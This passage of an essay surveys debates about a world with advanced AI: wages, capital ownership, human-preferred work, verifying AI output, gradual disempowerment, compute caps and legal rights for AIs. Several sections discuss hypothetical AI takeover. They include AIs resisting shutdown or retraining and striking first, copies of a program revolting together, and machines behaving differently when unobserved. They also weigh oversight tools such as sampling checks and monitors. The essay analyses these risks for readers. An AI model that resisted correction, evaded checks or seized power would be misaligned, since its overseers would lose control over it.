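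Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will grow as smoothly as Restrepo assumes. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 at the time, 16 per cent, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more computing, but later models have scored far higher. Slow growth in computing would delay Restrepo's result without changing it, unless growth stopped.

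### Who owns the machines

If most income goes to capital, people's living standards depend on how much capital they own. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

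In the past, capital needed workers. A worker can use only so many hammers, so when the rich bought more of them, the return on each hammer fell and wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20 and 40 per cent. If robots need no workers, their owners can keep adding more without raising anybody's wages, and capital's share rises towards 100 per cent.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Automation would also favour some kinds of capital over others, and a cheap house in Kansas City would be a poor investment. If income came to depend on the kinds of capital that automation favours, its Gini coefficient could reach about 0.95.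 The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Wealth inequality could then keep rising. If one family's fortune grows by 8 per cent a year and another's by 5 per cent, the ratio between them doubles about every 25 years and grows 17-fold in a century. The second family can't catch up by working, because work no longer pays much. Poor countries also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to bring modern equipment to underused workers. That helps little if the equipment doesn't need workers. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid it by building their robots elsewhere.

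Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100 per cent. For capital to grow without limit, its return must stay high enough to attract savers forever. Savers want perhaps 4 per cent a year after depreciation, so if fast progress makes a chip lose 30 per cent of its value every year, the chip has to earn 34 per cent. If returns fall below the level savers require, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 60 or 70 per cent. Albrecht adds that a tax on capital would hurt workers along the way, because each worker produces less with less capital.

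The point about taxes is sound for any period in which production still needs both people and machines. The point about 100 per cent matters less than it seems, because a capital share of 70 per cent would already be far outside the historical range, and most of that income would go to the few who own most of the capital. Albrecht also holds that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it, but in Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, machines end up as perfect substitutes and people still earn a wage, because an extra worker still adds to output.

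### Buyers who want a person

All these wage limits depend on the assumption that buyers don't care who does the work. A customer who insists on a human barber won't switch to a machine, even if it cuts hair for ten cents.

In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) sorts the jobs that might survive AGI into two groups. The first is protected by temporary barriers: robots take time to build, some knowledge has never been written down, people don't yet trust the machines, and some laws require a human. A violin repairer, for example, may keep her trade for years because the market is too small for anyone to build a robot for it. The second group depends on people valuing human involvement for its own sake, and includes personal connection, sport, art, religion, and the oversight of AI.

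Restrepo doubts that even the second group is safe. He asks whether you would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman team that knew you perfectly were available at any hour. Thompson and colleagues reply that sports audiences pay to see a human athlete struggle, which no amount of computing can replace. Both seem right about their own examples. People go to a therapist largely to feel better, and a machine might help them more than a human would, whereas sports fans want the competitors to be human.

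People's current spending supports this distinction. Chess programs have been better than any human for about two decades, yet fans still watched the 2024 world championship match, which had a prize fund of $2.5 million. A ticket to a big concert often costs more than several months of streaming nearly all recorded music, though part of the ticket price pays for the crowd and the occasion. On the other hand, most people get their cash from a machine and don't miss the bank clerk. There is much less evidence about nursing or childcare, because the alternative to a human today is a clumsy robot or none at all. A parent who refuses a robot nanny now may feel differently about one with a better safety record than any human.

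Machines may also get better at passing for people. In an interview with the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, Korinek expected human work to lose importance even in caregiving and the arts as AI learns to imitate human contact. Korinek and Suh mention a robot priest that deliberately makes occasional mistakes so that nobody notices it is a robot. Human providers would then need to prove they are human, much as organic farmers need a certificate.

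A society could also pass laws reserving jobs such as judge or priest for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing. But if a government held back automation broadly enough to maximise wages, the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it otherwise could.

How many people could live from such work depends on what others spend on it:

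```
average pay  =  s · Y / N

s = share of income spent on human work
Y = total income
N = number of people doing the work
```

The United States has 160 million workers, who receive about 60 per cent of the country's roughly $30 trillion income, or $112,000 each including benefits. If output grew tenfold, Americans would need to spend only 6 per cent of their income on human work to keep average pay at that level. If they spent 1 per cent, average pay would fall to about $19,000, which might still buy a lot of what machines make but perhaps not much land.

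Customers' time may limit demand for human services more than their money does. An hour of massage or conversation takes an hour of the customer's day. If all 340 million Americans bought eight hours of one-to-one attention a week, that would create 68 million full-time jobs at 40 hours a week, fewer than half of today's total. If each worker worked 20 hours a week instead, it would create 136 million jobs. Sport and music add few jobs because one singer can perform for a whole stadium.

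The calculation also assumes that everyone can afford to buy. If 1 per cent of Americans received nearly all the income, each of them would have to employ about 47 people to keep today's workforce in jobs.

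## What a world with lasting human institutions might look like

Dividends, taxes on capital and laws that reserve jobs for people all depend on institutions that people control. A shareholder who does everything worse than a machine still gets her dividend, as long as courts enforce her claim and the company obeys the courts. So people could go on owning things and making the laws even if machines exceeded them at every measurable ability. People could also lose control to machines that were still worse than humans at many tasks.

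### Ability and authority

Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, when he was four. Every adult at court could reason and fight better than he could, but ministers governed in his name until he took over the government himself in 1661. People often serve someone less able than themselves because they accept the law or custom that gives that person authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI's capability to keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) instead expects AGI to absorb power from whoever builds it.

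Ability still matters, because somebody has to enforce authority. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly opposed his policy in the Korean War. MacArthur knew far more than Truman about commanding armies, but he gave up his command. A revolt would have needed thousands of other officers, and they would have obeyed the president. A machine in MacArthur's place might revolt more easily if copies of the same program held the other posts, since the copies might all make the same choice.

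Formal authority has sometimes lasted for centuries after the power behind it had gone. For most of the time between 1192 and 1868, military rulers called shoguns governed Japan, but the emperors kept the throne and formally appointed them. This helped the shoguns, because an imperial appointment set them above rival warlords. In Britain the monarch still has the legal power to refuse a bill, though none has used it since 1708.

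In other cases the form disappeared as well. By the late seventh century, the Frankish kings had lost most of their power to officials called mayors of the palace. In 751 one of them, Pepin, took the title of king with the pope's support and sent the last king of the old family to a monastery. In India, the East India Company collected Bengal's taxes from 1765 under a grant from the Mughal emperor, and it issued coins in a Mughal emperor's name until 1835. In 1858 the British sent the last emperor into exile.

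The shoguns and the Company kept the old rulers in place only as long as they were useful. People could likewise remain useful to much abler machines, for example because a contract is valid only if a human signs it. They would be in a much weaker position than Truman, who could give an unwelcome order and have it obeyed.

### Chess after the engines

Human chess has thrived even though chess programs, called engines, are far stronger. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million members in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Professionals prepare with engines, and spectators use them to see who is winning, but players may not consult them during a game. People run federations, award titles and punish cheats. In 2019 officials caught Igors Rausis using a phone in the toilet at a tournament in Strasbourg. The international federation banned him for six years and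 took away his grandmaster title.

The main federation for correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, allows engines. A person still submits every move and wins the title, but nearly all games between the best players end in draws. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in a team of a human and a chess engine, the human can hardly do better than defer to the engine. The human player contributes much less than in over-the-board chess, where a ban on engines keeps the player important.

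Chess loses very little by banning machines, because the audience wants to watch people. But a bank that refused to use machines would lose customers to banks that used them. Chess is therefore encouraging evidence about sport and perhaps art, but weak evidence about banking, medicine or war.

### People own and govern while machines do the work

Machines might do nearly all the work while people own them, vote, choose the aims and check the results. *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story* (Clark, 2026) describes an early version of this at Anthropic. When Clark returned from parental leave in late February 2026, some of his colleagues had handed all their coding to the company's model Opus 4.6 and spent their time managing it and checking its output. Clark calls such people a "verification layer" on top of a much larger organisation of AI systems. The model also writes many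 of the company's strategy documents, so staff are working out how to show which parts they endorse. In one experiment, a single researcher set the initial directions for nine AI agents, which then did the research.

The difficulty is that checking takes human time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two costs that move apart. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing improves, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. A simple version is

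```
share checked  =  people × checks per person / machine output
```

If 100 people each check 20 pieces of work a day, they can check everything when the machines produce 2,000 pieces a day. If output doubles every year, they can check 3 per cent of it after five years and 0.1 per cent after ten.

Companies will also skip some checks that everyone else would want them to make. Suppose a check costs $50, one piece of work in 200 contains a serious error, and such an error costs the company $5,000. Checking saves the company $25 on average, which is less than the check costs. If the same error also costs other people $20,000, the check is worth $125 to society as a whole. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would give it a reason to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that, without a measure like this, there will be a drift towards a "Hollow Economy", in which output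 grows explosively and people have less and less control.

Clark reports that people are often what slows down the AI systems at Anthropic, and that one of the largest tasks is working out how to get out of the systems' way. Removing human checks is good management if the checks are useless, but useful checks also slow things down, and a company in a hurry may not be able to tell the two apart.

People can check some work they could never do themselves. Nobody could read all 17 million lines of Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer program checked every step. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can tell whether her knee still hurts. It is much harder to check work whose faults show up late or not at all, such as a pension plan for the next 40 years or a program with a cleverly hidden security flaw.

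Random sampling lets people judge the quality of far more machine work than they could inspect piece by piece. If inspectors pick 300 pieces at random and find no serious errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent contain one, whether the machines produced ten thousand pieces or ten billion. But some errors are so harmful that one in a million is too many, and showing with the same confidence that the rate is lower than that takes about three million checks with no errors found. The method also assumes that inspectors can recognise an error and that the machine behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking.

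Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people should approve every decision. They expect that reviewers would end up approving decisions without scrutiny, or that the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could also monitor more capable ones. These methods save human time, but they shift some of the trust from the AI doing the work to the machine monitoring it.

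The people who check AI's work may also lose their skill. Today's senior programmers learned to spot bad code by writing a lot of code themselves. In an interview with Cosmos Institute, Clark says he could judge an AI's advice about his father only because he had already thought and written about the relationship on his own. He worries about people who have no such practice outside their conversations with AI.

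Clark's interviewer, Brendan McCord, argued for total deference to machines, partly to provoke him. McCord said that people are bad at choosing, so it may be negligent to think for ourselves if a machine knows more. Clark replied that making mistakes is part of being human and that someone who always defers becomes an automaton. That is a reason for people to make their own decisions even if they are worse. It may persuade someone choosing a career, but probably not someone choosing a cancer treatment.

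An employer could test whether reviewers are really checking the machines' work by planting errors in it and counting how many they catch, as airports test their staff with fake weapons. People are still governing if reviewers catch most of the errors and if managers and voters regularly overrule a machine's recommendation and get their way, but not if reviewers approve 99.9 per cent of everything, including the planted errors.

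### Law and organisations set the pace

People may also stay in charge for a long time because they take up AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations change their rules and habits to suit. A breakthrough speeds up only the first stage. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

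Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

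Clark describes a legal barrier of this kind in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025). He says that when his baby bumps its head, he asks Claude for reassurance while he phones the advice nurse, but he can't hand Claude's assessment to his health provider. Even if Claude is right, a human has to repeat the assessment before anyone can prescribe anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. They think the market will push companies to control AI well, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They give the example of driverless cars, where Cruise and Uber were less careful than Waymo and both left the business, Cruise after California revoked its licence. California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, which shows that a regulator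 can still restrict even the most successful fleet. The market argument is weaker where carelessness mostly harms people outside the company, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

Software is a good test of their view, since programmers took up AI early and few laws stood in the way. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in 2026, cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With AI agents, the developers wrote eight times as much code but released only 30 per cent more software. This could happen if writing code had taken about a quarter of their time and became eight times as fast, while the rest of their work took as long as before.

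AI also appears to have displaced few workers so far. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may prefer not to tick the box, though in public they seem more inclined to exaggerate AI's role. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 per cent had made them because of AI already in use. The number of software engineers in the United States is still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that growth is about three percentage points a year slower than it would have been without AI.

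AI as Normal Technology describes software work as a "sandwich", in which AI does the middle part, writing the code, while people decide what to build and take responsibility for what they deliver. The essay predicts that better AI alone won't remove these outer layers. The data don't establish this, because they come from systems that were still bad at open-ended work. A machine that understood customers better than the staff did could also decide what to build. People would then keep only the responsibility, and they would keep it by choice. The essay accepts this and argues that law and shared norms can be used to hold humans accountable even after the technical obstacles are gone.

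In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself, because the limits on its power lie outside the machine. A better AI design doesn't modernise air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology. Narayanan (2026) is a little more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers. He says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), though he still doesn't expect a laboratory result to suddenly put everyone out of work.

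Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) add in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions need serious reform as well as protection. For example, if AI finds new drugs quickly but trials take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts many of these points about slow adoption but objects that they understate AI's impact. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the future systems Narayanan and Kapoor describe are so close to AGI that it is strange to call them normal. The dispute is partly about the word "normal", which Narayanan and Kapoor also apply to electricity.

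Competition from new companies is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. New factories could be laid out for electric motors from the start, while old ones had to be rebuilt, and a company that begins with AI likewise has no habits to change. Clark predicts that by November 2027 companies run entirely by AI will bring in tens of millions of dollars. If they do, and take customers from older firms, organisational habits will slow AI much less than they slowed electricity. If adoption stays slow, the number of working hours that involve AI should keep lagging far behind test scores, and older firms should keep most of their customers. Slow adoption would also only delay AI's effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world they describe.

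### Institutions survive while people lose influence

Elections, courts and companies could all continue under their present names while people's wishes mattered less and less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that people influence institutions in two ways. People vote and choose what to buy, and institutions also need people in order to function, which forces them to take some account of what people want. AI that replaces human labour and thought can weaken both kinds of influence. These examples show how:

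| | Needs people today for | Could rely instead on | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | work and spending | machine labour and trade between automated companies | wages, and the threat to strike or shop elsewhere |
| Culture | writing, teaching and company | AI writers, tutors and companions | much of their say over which ideas spread |
| State | taxes, soldiers and officials | taxes on AI companies, robots and automated offices | the power to refuse |

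People's power to refuse orders has mattered a great deal. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had been ordered to fire on demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Robots given the same orders would join the demonstrators only if someone had designed them to.

Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in one area to speed up changes in the others. If AI companies came to pay most of a country's taxes, its government would have a reason to listen to them first, and it would give them cheap land and light regulation, which would help them grow further. The companies could also pay for the media and the AI companions that shape what voters think is reasonable. Voters who spend their days with these companions may support giving AI more to do, which would make the companies larger still. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an effectively irreversible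 loss of human influence. The longer version of the paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), adds that this could happen without any single great advance in AI or any hostile machine.

Competition could shift decisions from people to AI even if nobody wants that outcome and every customer and shareholder chooses sensibly. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other hands its decisions to AI and grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years the second company is 2.6 times as large as the first and does 72 per cent of their joint business. After a century it does 87 per cent.

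Countries with oil provide a rough test, because an oil-rich government can pay its bills without taxing its citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies grew rich before they had strong parliaments, and their rulers still make most of the decisions. Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, more than half a century after all its adults had gained the vote, and its voters kept control of the money. Institutions that are already strong can apparently survive when a government stops depending on taxpayers. But Norway's government still needed its citizens as workers, police and soldiers, so it lost only one of its reasons to listen to them.

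*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that this outcome is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that really served them might give them more effective control over their circumstances. It adds that people might be able to deal with the problems as they appear.

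The point about better decisions holds as long as people can take the decisions back. Someone who lets a fund manager choose her shares still controls her savings because she can dismiss the manager, but she loses that control if nobody will carry out the dismissal.

Dealing with problems as they appear also depends on tools that may be becoming less effective. Voters could tax AI companies, buy shares in them through index funds, or ask AI advisers to warn them when an organisation stops serving its purpose, so that courts could step in. These remedies work if people use them while governments still need voters, but they might come too late if people wait until the harm is obvious. Index funds also exclude companies that never sell shares to the public, and machines that faithfully obey their owners don't protect people who own none.

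*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, shared by these scenarios, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Chip factories, power stations and data centres need a stable society. If job losses led to riots or a collapse in spending, progress in AI might stop before people lost control, but the unrest or economic collapse would still harm them.

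Since the change would be gradual, it should show up in statistics. In 2024 the American federal government got more than four fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of which depend on people's work. A steep fall in that share would be an early sign. Researchers could also track how often a policy becomes law when a large majority wants it and the biggest AI companies oppose it. The most direct evidence would come if people tried to switch off an automated system and could not because too much depended on it.

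### Societies limit the machines

Aguirre wants people to decide not to build some machines. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, which he calls Tool AI, and prohibit systems with all three, at least until people know how to control them. A program that is brilliant at designing proteins but does nothing else would be allowed, and so would a general assistant that needs constant supervision.

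Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would require developers to report how much computing they use, and would cap how much they could use to train and run a system. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Regulation would get stricter as systems became riskier. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, and the chips could contain a lock, like the security features in a phone.

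A fixed cap on compute would become looser every year as algorithms improved. If the gain is threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a system just under the cap could use 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If it is tenfold, as Epoch AI's newsletter suggests, the factor would be 100,000. To keep capability steady, regulators would have to lower the cap to a third or a tenth of its level each year, and the cap would eventually restrict ordinary computers.

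Countries would also have to trust each other. Aguirre compares the task to controlling nuclear weapons, which have spread less than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. However, a country that gives up AGI might also give up economic growth, unlike one that gives up nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but in their debate with Patel they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty.

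Clark thinks it would probably be good to slow AI down if people could do it elegantly, but he sees companies and countries locked in competition. He expects a movement to freeze many existing jobs in "bureaucratic amber". In Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that this might be an acceptable bargain, much as a welfare state makes free trade easier to accept. Clark doubts that protected jobs would feel meaningful. Laws protecting jobs would be easier for one country to pass alone because they would limit how people use machines without limiting how capable the machines become.

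O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, make similar proposals but start from a different premise, blaming an economy that aims at endless growth. They would cap resource use, treat AI as a commons and favour tools over autonomous agents. They also want developers to aim for good enough results instead of the highest possible. Their proposals would require a much bigger political change than Aguirre's, and Aguirre already considers political will the main thing missing.

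Even if Aguirre succeeded, machines might still surpass people on every measure. His rules allow one tool to be the best at chemistry, another at surgery and a third at folding laundry, as long as none combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence. The rules would mainly prevent a single machine from beating people on every test. Even that could be difficult, because someone could link many permitted tools together, and regulators would have to decide when the combination counted as a single system.

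Limits would seem more likely if a leading company abandoned a profitable training run because the law forbade it, or if rival governments let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Speeches and declarations would be poor evidence that limits were coming.

### Legal rights for AIs

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest giving AIs a reason to respect human law. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) considers AIs that have their own goals and could do great harm. People would want to switch off or retrain such an AI, and the AI would want to prevent that. The two sides would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is safer striking first whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

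Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. An AI could then get some of what it wants through trade, and each deal would give both sides a reason to keep the peace for the sake of the next. Companies already have these rights without being human. A simplified condition for peace, which leaves out what the AI would lose in a failed attack, is

```
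g / r  >  p · W

g = what the AI gains each year from trade with people
r = the yearly rate at which it discounts the future
p = the chance that an attack would succeed
W = what the AI would gain from a successful attack
```

If *g* is 1, *r* is 5 per cent and *W* is 100, trade is worth 20 to the AI. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of success is worth only 10, so the AI prefers peace. If the chance rises to 30 per cent, the attack is worth more than trade.

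This example also shows the proposal's main weakness. As machines get better at everything, people have less to offer them, so *g* falls, while *p* probably rises. The bargain is therefore most reliable when machines are roughly as capable as people, and becomes less so as they pull ahead. It could still be worth having if it kept the peace while people learned to build AIs they could trust.

Property rights could also speed up the loss of human influence. An AI doesn't retire or die, and it may spend very little. If AIs started with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 8 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of all wealth after about 97 years without breaking any laws. A tax could prevent this, but only if the AIs kept obeying the tax authorities.

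Courts would face practical problems too. If an AI signs a contract and then makes a thousand copies of itself, it isn't clear which of them owes the money. Deleting one copy is hardly a punishment if the others survive. A company might blame an AI with no money for damage the company caused, so lawmakers would have to keep the developers liable.

Whether AIs need such incentives depends on how they would behave without them. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about this in their debate with Patel, especially about how much we can infer from today's AIs mostly seeming nice. AIs that greatly outnumbered and outthought us would respect our laws without needing property if they still cared about people. Otherwise, legal rights might restrain them only while human courts could still enforce a judgment. The first real test would be whether an AI with no company behind it paid a person who had won a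 lawsuit against it.
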